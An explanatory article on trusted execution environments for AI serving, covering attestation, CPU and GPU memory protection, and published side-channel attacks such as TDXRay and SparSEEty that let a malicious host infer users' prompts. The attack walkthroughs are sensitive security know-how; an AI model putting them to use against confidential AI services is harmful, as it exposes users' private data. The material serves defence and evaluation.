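# Trusted Execution Environments for AI: Attestation, Reproducible Environments, and Privacy Compared with Cryptography

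## What a trusted execution environment is and whom it protects from whom

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer in which the processor shields running code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. The processor also produces signed evidence of which software it loaded there, so that people can check it remotely. Most Android phones use TEEs for tasks such as mobile payments, cloud companies rent them out, and several AI companies now run private chat services inside them. The field is usually called confidential computing.

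Suppose a company has trained a model to read medical scans, and a hospital wants to run it over patient records on a rented cloud server, which the cloud provider's administrators control. The hospital does not want the company or the cloud provider to see the records. The company does not want the hospital or the cloud provider to copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

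Ordinary encryption solves part of this problem. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) divides data into three states: at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use (during computation). Encrypted disks protect data at rest, and encrypted connections protect data in transit. TEEs are designed to protect data in use, which ordinary software must decrypt before it can compute on it. Without a TEE, the scan and the model's weights are both unencrypted in the server's memory while the model reads the scan. Anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can copy them.

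### Confidentiality, integrity and attestation

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, defines a TEE as an environment that prevents unauthorised parties from viewing data in use (confidentiality) and from altering the data or the code (integrity). The unauthorised parties it lists are other programs, the host operating system and hypervisor, administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access.

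Attestation, the production of checkable evidence, is optional in the Consortium's definition of a TEE but required in its definition of confidential computing. The hospital cannot do without it. As the Consortium's director, Bursell, points out in the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, if you do not trust the operator to leave your program alone, you have no reason to believe the operator's assurance that the program is in a TEE at all. Published explanations of TEEs tend to skip attestation. Of the 36 that McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) examined in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, 23 mentioned isolation and only four described a check on the software.

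TEEs do not guarantee availability. The host still allocates processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can withhold them at any moment, so *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* leaves denial of service outside its threat model. The confidentiality guarantee is also limited. The Consortium's stated aim is to make snooping by the machine's owner uneconomic, and it excludes attackers who probe the chip with an electron microscope or tamper with it at the factory. Researchers have also broken real TEEs by cheaper methods, including side channels, which leak information through how a computation behaves, such as its timing or pattern of memory accesses, rather than through its output.

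### Who can stop trusting whom

In the example, the hospital is the data owner and the company is the model owner. The cloud provider is the operator, meaning whoever runs the physical machine and controls its host software. Intel, AMD or NVIDIA is the chip maker. Two more parties matter once a model is in service. The user sends it questions, and the auditor is an outsider who wants evidence about the model or how it is run. One organisation can hold several of these roles. A company that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and operator, and a TEE there protects users from the company itself.

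| Party | Can stop trusting | Must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | The operator and its other customers; also the model owner, if the code in the TEE gives it no route to the data | The chip maker; the code in the TEE and whoever reviewed it |
| Model owner | The operator; also the data owner, if the code gives it no route to the weights | The chip maker; the code in the TEE and whoever reviewed it |
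| User | The operator and the staff of the company behind the service | The chip maker; the service's code; the app on the user's device that checks the evidence |
| Auditor | The operator's and model owner's word about which software a TEE loaded | The chip maker; the code; other evidence that no undeclared work ran elsewhere |

The operator has no row because it is the party the hardware excludes. Reshetova and Bilbao stress that excluding the host is not an accusation of malice. They argue that host software is large and so gives attackers many openings, which makes a guest safer if it does not depend on that software.

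The chip maker appears in every row, and having to trust it is the main drawback of the arrangement. Gloria Z (2026) observes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who holds the manufacturer's keys could produce valid evidence for any software, without possessing a chip. Outsiders cannot inspect how the manufacturer designed the chip or handled its keys. A hospital and a software company can probably accept that, since neither has much reason to fear that Intel will conspire against it. Two states checking each other's compliance with a treaty have more reason to worry, particularly if every chip maker has its headquarters in one of them.

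The conditions about the code matter just as much, because a TEE keeps the operator out, but only the program inside it can keep the hospital and the model company from seeing each other's data. If that program copies patient records into a log that the company can read, the hardware will not stop it.

Naming the adversary also helps lay readers. McCall and colleagues tested explanations on 966 crowdworkers and found that plain descriptions of specific attacks a TEE prevents improved understanding the most. Willingness to use the technology barely changed. The researchers think this is because people have privacy worries that a TEE does not address. The table supports this interpretation, because a user who distrusts the purpose of a service gains little from knowing that its host cannot see the data.

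### How a distant party checks the evidence

Attestation uses three standard tools. One is the cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. NIST, the US standards institute, requires that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, or an input that produces a hash chosen in advance. A hash can therefore be used to identify the data it was computed from. The processor hashes the software and settings it loads into a TEE, and this hash is called the measurement.

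A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not hide the message.

The checker still needs to know that a public key belongs to a genuine chip. A certificate, which is a signed statement that ties a key to an identity, provides this evidence. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, compare it to an identity card, which a government issues to tie a name to a face. The chip maker keeps a root key and uses it to certify the attestation key inside each processor, often through intermediate certificates. This creates a certificate chain that a checker can follow from the maker's public root key to any chip.

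In the hospital's case the procedure, called remote attestation, runs roughly as follows.

1. The operator loads the agreed program into a TEE, and the processor measures it. Nothing in the program is secret yet, because the operator supplied it.
2. The hospital sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
3. The processor signs an attestation report containing the measurement, the hardware version and the nonce.
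4. The hospital follows the certificate chain to the chip maker, compares the measurement with the one it expected and looks for its nonce, which rules out an old report.
5. Only then does it send the key that decrypts the records. This last step is key release, and the model company goes through the same procedure before it releases the key to the weights.

The operator carries all these messages, so the hospital also needs a private channel to the program in the TEE. Costan and Devadas describe the standard method, a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The hospital picks a secret a and sends gᵃ mod p. The program picks a secret b and sends back gᵇ mod p. Each can now compute gᵃᵇ mod p, which they use as their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen both messages cannot feasibly compute it. However, the exchange alone would not stop the operator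 from posing as the program and setting up one key with each side. The processor therefore signs a hash of the two messages together with the measurement, so the hospital knows that it shares the key with the program it checked.

The party that checks the report is the verifier. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture document from the internet's main standards body, separates the verifier from the "relying party" that acts on its verdict, though one machine often does both jobs. It also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about the system. Attestation supplies evidence of trustworthiness, but the hospital still has to decide whether to trust the system.

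The nonce guards against replay, but memory is also vulnerable to it. Costan and Devadas give the example of an investor who sends encrypted orders to a broker. An eavesdropper who can neither read nor forge the orders can still record one, watch the market to learn whether it was a purchase or a sale, and resend it whenever she chooses. An operator might likewise put an old encrypted copy of some data back into memory. Encryption alone does not provide freshness, the guarantee that a program reads the latest version written.

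The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for these protections to hold, including the silicon, the firmware and the software in the TEE. A smaller base leaves less to review and fewer places where a bug could break the protections.

### The cryptographic alternatives

Other techniques protect data in use without relying on a chip maker. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a computation correctly without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. These techniques take far more computing time than a TEE.

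Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what is published, usually by adding random noise. A hospital that trains a model inside a perfect TEE may still need differential privacy if it releases the model, because a trained model can reveal individual records to people who query it.

### From single programs to GPUs

Early trusted hardware had a very large trusted computing base. According to Costan and Devadas, evidence from the original Trusted Platform Module, a security chip on the motherboard, covered all the software on the computer. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) reduced this to an enclave, a TEE that protects a single program. In their example of an image-processing service for hospitals, the enclave holds the code that decrypts, processes and re-encrypts the images, while the code that receives and stores the encrypted files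 stays outside. They admired the idea, but after reviewing the first version of SGX they concluded that a security-conscious developer could not "in good conscience" rely on it for remote computation.

Enclaves also required purpose-built software and offered little memory. Confidential virtual machines (confidential VMs), such as those built on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, relaxed both limits by protecting a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Existing applications run in them largely unchanged, but the trusted computing base again includes a complete guest operating system.

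These protections did not extend to the hardware that runs most AI computation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), a report on how AI developers could make claims that others can check, described this gap. Researchers had run machine learning inside TEEs on general-purpose processors and GPUs, but not on chips designed for AI. One demonstration trained a small image classifier in a CPU enclave at 12.9 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 12.3 without protection, and reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 92.4%. Large models needed specialised accelerators, and each new accelerator design would need its own investment in security. The report called on industry and academia to develop security features for AI accelerators or, failing that, to agree on best practices for using existing secure hardware. It highlighted the guarantee that a model would never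 leave a particular chip as especially promising.

Much of that has since happened. Microsoft Azure announced a preview of confidential VMs with NVIDIA's H100 GPU in 2023 and later made them generally available. In June 2026, Gloria Z cited private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil that were already in production on confidential VMs. She also reported that GPU support remains less mature than CPU support. The largest models do not fit in a single TEE, so the protected area has to span several devices, and a guarantee that ties a model to one chip is of little use.

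### Loaded, correct, reproducible

An attestation report supports only the claim that a particular chip loaded particular software. Showing that the software is correct, or that someone else could obtain the same result, requires separate evidence for each.

The measurement describes the software only at launch, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the guest operating system can change what runs. The measurement is also a hash, which people can't interpret until someone links it to source code they can read. A reproducible build provides that link, because anyone who repeats it from the same source and tools gets an identical binary and hence the same hash. A transparency log, a public append-only record in which later alterations are detectable, helps expose a special version that a company has prepared for one victim.

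Checking correctness requires code review and testing. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI agent in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and confirms through attestation that it is exactly the intended software. The agent sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude, which runs outside the TEE, so Anthropic receives them. The software is doing what its developer wrote, and no protection has failed. A user who took the attestation as proof of privacy would be wrong about what the program does.

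Reproducing a result means running the computation again and comparing the results. Suppose the model company reports, from an attested run, that its model found 94 of 100 tumours in a test set. If the scoring script counts some scans twice, the figure is wrong even though the attestation is valid, and every rerun of the script will return the same wrong 94. A correct script might give 91 on a second run if the program makes random choices. A reproducible build fixes the program but not its output. An auditor can check whether results reproduce by repeating randomly chosen past computations, but needs the inputs to do so. If the inputs are patient records, the rerun generally has to take place inside a TEE as well.

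## How processors and GPUs protect data and models in use

When a server runs a model inside a TEE, the hardware encrypts the data in some parts of the machine. In other parts, the data is in plaintext and the hardware only blocks unauthorised access. The difference matters for physical tampering, because access checks don't stop a probe, but a probe on an encrypted wire picks up only ciphertext.

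### The path of a prompt and a set of weights

Suppose the hospital runs the company's model in a confidential VM on a rented server with an NVIDIA GPU. A radiologist sends a prompt consisting of a scan and a question about it. The encrypted connection ends inside the VM, so the host's network software handles only ciphertext. The model's weights arrive as an encrypted file, which the VM can decrypt because the company released the key after checking the attestation report.

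The VM decrypts the data and the model inside the processor, where they remain in plaintext in the core's registers and in the caches, the small, fast memories on the chip. Encrypting every cache access would be too slow, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), so the processor encrypts data when it leaves the chip for main memory. To reach the GPU, the data crosses PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices. If the model is too big for one GPU, intermediate results also travel between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link.

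| Stop | State of the data | What keeps the host out |
|---|---|---|
| Processor registers and caches | Plaintext | Access checks inside the chip |
| The VM's private main memory | Encrypted | A key that host software cannot read, plus ownership checks |
| Shared memory and the PCIe link to the GPU | Encrypted | Keys that only the VM and the GPU hold |
| GPU memory (H100) | Plaintext | A firewall in the GPU |
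| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext on the Hopper generation (H100, H200), encrypted on the newer Blackwell (B200, B300) | On Hopper, the fact that one VM holds all the connected GPUs and switches |

The model's answer returns by the same route. The weights stay in GPU memory while the service runs, so an access check, rather than encryption, protects them for most of the time they are in use.

### How the processor keeps the host out

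AMD's chips contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which creates a random encryption key for each confidential VM. It loads the key into the memory controller over an interface that the hypervisor cannot use. Every memory request carries a number that identifies the VM it came from, and the controller uses that number to select the key. When the VM pauses, for example to let the hypervisor handle an interrupt, the hardware encrypts the VM's registers too.

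Intel's TDX works similarly. The key number sits in the upper bits of the memory address, and TDX reserves a range of these numbers for confidential VMs (Intel, 2026). Only the TDX module can create valid addresses that use them. This module is Intel-signed software that runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot access.

Encryption alone does not stop a malicious hypervisor from tampering with a VM's memory. A VM uses its own memory addresses, and the hypervisor keeps the table that translates them into physical locations because it has to share out the machine's memory. Asad and colleagues list four things a malicious hypervisor could do with that control without the encryption key. It could point an address at a different page (remapping), put an old ciphertext back (replay), make two addresses share a page (aliasing) or overwrite a page with garbage (corruption).

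AMD's answer is the Reverse Map Table, which has one entry for each 4 KB page of physical memory. The entry records which VM owns the page, at which of that VM's addresses the page belongs, and whether the VM has accepted it. The processor consults the entry whenever the VM touches private memory. Asad and colleagues trace a remapping attack through it:

1. The VM stores a secret at its address A, which the hypervisor has placed on physical page X. The entry for X gives this VM as the owner and A as the address, and marks the page as accepted.
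2. The hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the same VM at address A. The instruction for doing this always clears the "accepted" mark. The hypervisor then changes its translation table so that A leads to Y.
3. The VM reads A. The processor finds the right owner and address in the entry for Y but no acceptance, so it raises an exception instead of returning data.
4. The VM has already accepted a page at A once, so it can conclude that the hypervisor swapped the page, and it should shut down.

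The last step depends on the VM's own operating system. If that operating system simply accepted the new page, the hypervisor could switch between X and Y at will. The table also blocks the host from writing to a VM's private pages, and a related check blocks devices from accessing them.

On Intel machines, the TDX module maintains the translation table for private pages, and the hypervisor must request changes through it. The hardware keeps an ownership bit for every 64-byte line of memory, which it sets when a confidential VM writes the line and clears when anything else does. If the host reads a private line, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the data. The host can still overwrite the line, but the VM then gets an error the next time it reads it. Intel therefore detects corruption by the host after it happens, whereas AMD prevents it.

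The launch measurement begins before the VM runs, when the hypervisor supplies the initial contents of memory and the Secure Processor or the TDX module hashes them together with their layout. If the hash left out the layout, a host could rearrange approved code into a different program with the same measurement. Li, Yang and colleagues note in *SoK*, a survey of server TEEs, that a confidential VM's measurement usually covers only the first firmware to load. That firmware must then check the operating system and applications, so the hospital's evidence about the program that handles its scans depends on this chain of checks.

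The main products differ in what they protect and in what signs the attestation evidence. On TDX, for instance, an enclave supplied by Intel signs the evidence, and the host runs that enclave outside the VM (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, *ENCLAVEX*, 2026).

| TEE | Unit protected | Who signs the report | What memory protection leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX (current servers) | Part of one program | An Intel-supplied enclave, with a key that Intel certifies | Freshness against physical attackers; also integrity, which an optional check restores in part |
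| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | An Intel-supplied enclave, with a key that Intel certifies | As for SGX |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The AMD Secure Processor, with a key derived from fuses in the chip | Integrity and freshness against physical attackers; the host can read ciphertext unless a newer feature hides it |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a customer's rented one | AWS | Any barrier against AWS that AWS did not build itself |
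| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | Security hardware in the chip, with a key that the chip's builder certifies | Integrity and freshness against physical attackers |

Sources disagree on whether Nitro Enclaves are a hardware technology. Li and colleagues exclude them from their survey as a purely software design, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) counts the Nitro System among the hardware technologies. A more practical problem is that AWS designs the system, operates it and signs the attestation report. This matters little to a customer who wants protection from other tenants or from its own administrators, but one who wants protection from AWS has to rely on the company's design, its service terms and a third-party review.

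### Why server memory encryption lacks freshness

The first version of SGX protected memory more thoroughly than any product in the table. As Wilke describes in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (2025), the processor mixed a new counter value into every write, so encrypting the same data twice never produced the same ciphertext. A short authentication code stored with each block revealed any alteration. A hash tree covered all the counters and codes, and its root never left the chip. If an attacker restored an old block with its old counter and code, the check against the root would fail.

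Each memory access required checking or updating a path through the tree, and the tree and codes took up roughly 25% extra memory. Intel limited protected memory to 256 MB, shared by every enclave on the machine. A language model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, some sixty times that limit. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), which proposes a different memory design, attributes the industry's move to lighter encryption to these overheads.

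When Intel brought SGX to its larger servers in 2021, it dropped the counters and the tree and adopted a standard encryption mode called AES-XTS. Protected memory rose to 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB in a server with two. TDX and SEV-SNP use the same kind of encryption and rely on ownership checks to keep the host from tampering. AMD's ownership table needs 16 bytes per 4 KB page, or 4 GB for 1 TB of memory, whereas SGX's original scheme would have needed about 250 GB.

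The new mode encrypts each 16-byte block P at address a as

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here E is encryption with the memory key, T is a value that the hardware derives from the address a, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. Because T differs between addresses, the same data gives different ciphertexts at different addresses. The encryption is called deterministic because nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

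As a toy example, suppose the hospital's program pads its verdict on each scan to 16 bytes and always writes it to the same address. Suppose also that an observer can see the ciphertext that reaches memory. The ciphertext is shortened here to four characters.

| Scan | Program writes | Observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | 7F3A |
| 2 | clear | 7F3A |
| 3 | tumour | C218 |
| 4 | clear | 7F3A |

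The observer can tell that the third patient's result differs from the others. If the observer also knows that scan 1 was healthy, perhaps after submitting it as a test, they can read every later verdict without breaking the cipher or learning the key. Intel calls this kind of encryption a codebook and notes that each 16-byte block gets its own. Scan pixels and model weights rarely repeat exactly at one address, so they leak little this way. The main danger is with short values that a program keeps rewriting, which Wilke showed can include pieces of cryptographic keys. A program can hide repeated values by adding random bytes to each block, which takes extra space. The bytes must be fresh at every write, because adding them only once just makes the codebook longer.

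The lack of freshness is a separate weakness, which an attacker can exploit if they can write to memory as well as read it. After scan 3, the attacker puts 7F3A back, the processor decrypts it without raising an error, and the program reads "clear" for a patient with a tumour. Some Intel servers can attach a 28-bit authentication code to each line of memory, but the code is stored in the same memory modules as the data, so the attacker can restore the old code along with the old data.

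Host software cannot be this observer on SGX and TDX, which prevent it from reading the ciphertext. SEV-SNP originally let the hypervisor read it, but current AMD chips have a feature called ciphertext hiding that prevents this. A customer can require the feature at launch and confirm in the attestation report that it is active. Where host software is blocked, people with physical access could still observe the ciphertext. Intel rates its protection against physical attacks as "partial" for confidentiality and absent for replay. It also treats attacks with an interposer, a device inserted between the processor and its memory, as outside the scope of this encryption. Researchers have since built and used such devices.

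The cloud company usually runs the hypervisor and also hosts the physical machines. Asad and colleagues observe that SEV-SNP's threat model classifies the company as untrusted in the first role and trusted in the second. A hospital may accept this because a compromised administrator account is easier to imagine than a technician rewiring memory modules. The protection is much weaker for anyone whose adversary controls the data center.

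### How the GPU joins the protected area

NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. The company has published few specifications, so in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design from patents, talks, driver code and experiments. They could modify only the kernel driver, the one open-source component, and they present some of their account as informed guesswork.

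The GPU starts up in this order:

1. Someone with control of the host sets a mode flag on the GPU, which takes effect at the next reset.
2. During the reset, the GPU's internal processors start one another in sequence and check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware.
3. The GPU raises a firewall against the host. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading all 16 MB of the GPU's register space, through which a host normally controls the device. In ordinary mode 7.94% of the fields returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode only 0.02% did, or 1,042 fields, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to disclose what those contain.
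4. The driver inside the confidential VM and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive 44 keys, which separate different kinds of traffic.
5. The VM requests the GPU's attestation report, checks it and only then marks the GPU as ready for work.

The fifth step is necessary because the host controls the flag in the first step. A host could leave confidential mode off or install genuine but outdated firmware with a known flaw, and NVIDIA's signature would still be valid. The report contains 64 measurement records covering the GPU's firmware and settings. The GPU signs the report with a key that it derives at boot and certifies with an identity key burned into the chip at the factory. The report does not identify the model or program running on the GPU, so evidence about those has to come from the confidential VM.

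Once the GPU is ready, the VM can send it the weights. Neither can read the other's private memory, so they exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory, which the host can also see. The driver encrypts a chunk of the weights in the VM's private memory and copies the ciphertext to the buffer. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region, which can cover about 90% of the GPU's memory. The VM sends prompts the same way.

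Unlike main memory, this link provides freshness. Both ends advance a counter with every message, so an old message fails the check if the host resends it. This adds little overhead because messages arrive in order and one counter can serve a whole channel, whereas main memory would need a counter for every block.

The host can still learn something from the staging buffer. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands but not their headers, and that one header field can reveal the type of command. They also timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. They recommended encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences.

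Data inside the H100 is in plaintext. The H100's memory shares a sealed package with the processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the connections. The RTX PRO 6000 has video memory outside the GPU chip and encrypts the traffic to that memory, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025). It is less clear whether the B200, the successor to the H100, encrypts its memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they list only the PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink as encrypted boundaries. Unless NVIDIA states otherwise, it is safer for a buyer to assume that the B200's memory relies on access control, like the H100's.

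Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator holds the decryption key. The CPU passes along data it cannot decrypt, so it needs no TEE. In another design, the system attaches an accelerator with no protection of its own to the CPU's TEE as an extension. This works with chips that lack a confidential mode, but the protection then depends on whoever controls the connection.

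### Multi-GPU and rack-scale support at the end of 2026

| Product | GPUs in one confidential VM or protected rack | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 1, or 8 in a special mode | Plaintext |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1 | None |
| B200, B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, as announced | Encrypted, as announced |

Protected PCIe, a mode for H100 and H200 servers, assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to a single confidential VM. It encrypts the link to the CPU but not the NVLink connections between GPUs, so it does not protect against someone who taps those connections inside the server.

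In August 2025, NVIDIA still supported only one B200 GPU per confidential VM, according to its release notes. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s with encrypted NVLink. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists the same capability for B300 servers. Eight GPUs are enough to serve many large models, including the 397-billion-parameter model that Asad and Grunseid ran.

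There is less evidence that confidential computing is available across whole racks. The Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat described it at its announcement in early 2026 as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across all of them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Rubin as a supported platform. Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave had the hardware in service by October, but a rented rack may not have confidential mode switched on. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a compatibility list for running containers in confidential VMs, includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 but nothing from the Rubin generation. It also omits the B300, so Rubin's absence is only weak evidence that it lacks support. Anyone planning to rely on a protected rack should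 first ask the provider for a valid attestation report from one.

Confidential mode also restricts jobs that span several servers. Large training clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode. Data for another server must therefore return to the confidential VM, which encrypts it before it goes onto the network.

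### What the hardware does not promise

TEEs do not promise to hide traffic patterns or keep a service available. The host carries every network packet and schedules every processor, which reveals when a prompt arrived, roughly how long it was and how long the answer took. If the service sends its answer word by word, the number of packets also shows the answer's approximate length. Padding messages to a standard size and sending them at fixed intervals would hide much of this, but it would waste bandwidth and slow replies. Commercial TEE makers also typically exclude leaks through shared caches and similar structures inside the processor from their threat models, according to Li and colleagues.

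The hardware also doesn't restrict what the loaded code sends out or whom it lets in. Schambach and colleagues give the example of Kubernetes, which many companies use to start and manage programs across a cluster. A Kubernetes administrator can use a routine command to open a session inside a confidential VM and read the data there with full privileges. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the VM's own software accepts the request. Their remedy is to measure the AI application separately, release keys to it instead of to the whole VM, and disable the functions that copy out a program's memory.

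Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that both users and model owners be able to audit where their data goes inside the loaded software. For example, a serving program that writes the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk would expose them to the operator.

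## How the protection has been broken

Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, usually without defeating the encryption. The attacks differ most in the access they require, which customers can use to judge whom to worry about. Each attack below assumes that the attacker controls the host software, as a malicious cloud administrator would. Some also require control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, and others require someone to open the machine.

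| Attack | Access needed besides the host software | Property that was missing | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay (2026) | None | Concealment of which memory a VM uses | Intel TDX |
| SparSEEty (2026) | None | Concealment of which memory a VM uses | Intel TDX |
| Skyfall (2026) | None | Removal of leftover VM data from the processor | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Mior (2026) | The BIOS and an add-on card | A fully initialised page-ownership table | AMD SEV-SNP |
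| Milan seed extraction (2026) | The memory chip that holds the server's firmware, which software can rewrite | Secrecy of the seed behind the signing keys | AMD EPYC 7003 ("Milan") |
| TEE.fail (2025) | A device on the memory bus | Encryption that varies from one write to the next | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | A device on the memory bus | Freshness | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

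### What a malicious host can observe

TDX prevents the host from reading a VM's memory, but the host can still learn which parts of it the VM is using. Because the host allocates physical memory, TDX lets it temporarily withdraw a page, and the host then learns when the VM next needs that page. The VM and the host also share the processor's caches, where small timing differences show which 64-byte line the VM accessed. Neither method reveals the memory's contents directly, but the host can infer information about a secret if the program's choice of memory location depends on it.

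Language models have a step like that. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into short pieces, called tokens, and looks up each token's number in a table. Each entry stays at the same place in memory until the service restarts. Suppose the entry for "tumour" is on one memory page and the entry for "benign" is on another. A host that knows the layout can see which page the tokenizer reads and tell which word the radiologist typed.

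Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, in *TDXRay* (2026), turned this into a working attack on the serving program llama.cpp. They learned the layout by sending the service their own prompts for about six hours. After that, they had to observe each user's prompt only once. They scored each recovered prompt by its similarity to the original:

similarity = 1 − d / L

Here d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text. Recovering "tumor" instead of "tumour" would score 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The average score over 500 test questions was 91.5% with Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2% with Google's Gemma 3. The researchers recovered 287 of the questions perfectly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3. They also submitted 500 fictitious personal profiles. With Gemma 3, they recovered complete credit card details from 93.6% of the profiles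 and the US Social Security number from 99.8%. Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 with Gemma 3, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

The test conditions favored the attacker, since the models had only one billion parameters and the VM had a single virtual processor. A busy service that handles many prompts at once would probably produce a noisier record. A confidential GPU would not prevent the attack, because tokenization normally happens on the CPU. Keeping the weights secret would not prevent it either, because the attacker needs only the model's vocabulary, and companies that fine-tune a public model usually keep its vocabulary. In the hospital's case, the attack would expose the radiologist's question but not the scan, because pixels do not go through the text tokenizer.

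Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Intel responded in a short advisory, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following Intel's side-channel guidance. AMD, whose processors the researchers did not test, classified the techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP in its own notice, also titled *TDXRay*. Both companies leave the problem to the developers of the serving software.

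Some serving programs also leak information while the model itself runs. In many models, only a small share of the neurons are active for each token. Programs such as PowerInfer save time by skipping the weights of inactive neurons, so the host can see which neurons each token activates. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) ran PowerInfer in a TDX VM and recorded the on/off pattern of 100 neurons in the first layer, less than 0.03% of the model's neurons of that type. They searched for text that produced the same pattern in their own copy of the model, and recovered prompts and responses with BLEU scores above 0.95. (BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, and identical texts score 1.) The monitoring slowed the service by 3.7% to 7.2%.

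This attack requires a copy of the model's weights but no prompts from the attacker. Private fine-tuning offers little protection if the underlying model is public. When Jo and colleagues added a small set of private weights that the attacker did not have, they still reached scores above 0.9 by monitoring at most 400 neurons.

An operator can stop the leak by turning off the optimisation, which loses a speedup of up to twofold, or by running the whole model on a confidential GPU. Moving only the busiest half of the neurons to the GPU is unreliable. Three of the five models tested remained fully recoverable from the half left on the CPU, while for a fourth the score fell to 0.03. Jo and colleagues warn of a similar risk in other common ways of speeding up a model, including mixture-of-experts routing, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. When the prompt determines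 which work a program skips, an observer can use what was skipped to infer the prompt.

### The cost of hiding memory accesses

The principled defence is oblivious RAM, a way of arranging and reading memory so that an observer who sees every address learns only how many accesses the program made. Hornetz and colleagues stored Llama 3.2's token table this way, and lookups took 53 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table. They considered the slowdown acceptable because a lookup still took only microseconds, far less than running the model.

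*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion after measuring a complete serving system on a TDX server with an H100. A conventional oblivious RAM made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower, so users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first word of an answer, and 5.1 times as long in the worst case.

The alternative builds on an older scheme with fast lookups. The program stores the table in a secret random order and keeps recently used entries in a side list, which it scans in full at every lookup. If the entry it needs is already in the list, it reads an unused dummy slot from the table instead. The observer therefore sees the program read a new, random-looking slot each time, whether or not the prompt repeats a word. Eventually the dummy slots run out and the program has to reshuffle the whole table, which takes long enough to stall the service.

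Because a tokenizer's table never changes, OTRO can avoid the stall by keeping several copies, each in its own secret order, and reshuffling a used-up copy in the background while the others are in use. It also splits long prompts into chunks, so the CPU can tokenize one chunk while the GPU processes the previous one.

For prompts of 2,000 words, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long to produce the first word with protection as without it, although the wait was still only about a quarter of a second. At 100,000 words there was no extra delay. The copies took up between 1.2 and 2.4 GB of memory, which is modest for a server that holds a large model.

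The method fails when the GPU processes a prompt faster than the CPU can reshuffle the table. Llama-3.1-8B uses about 24 copies of the table per second and the CPU can rebuild 28, so it doesn't run out. Gemma-3-4B, a smaller and faster model, uses 48 per second but the CPU rebuilds only 14, so its users waited 1.4 to 1.9 times as long even with long prompts.

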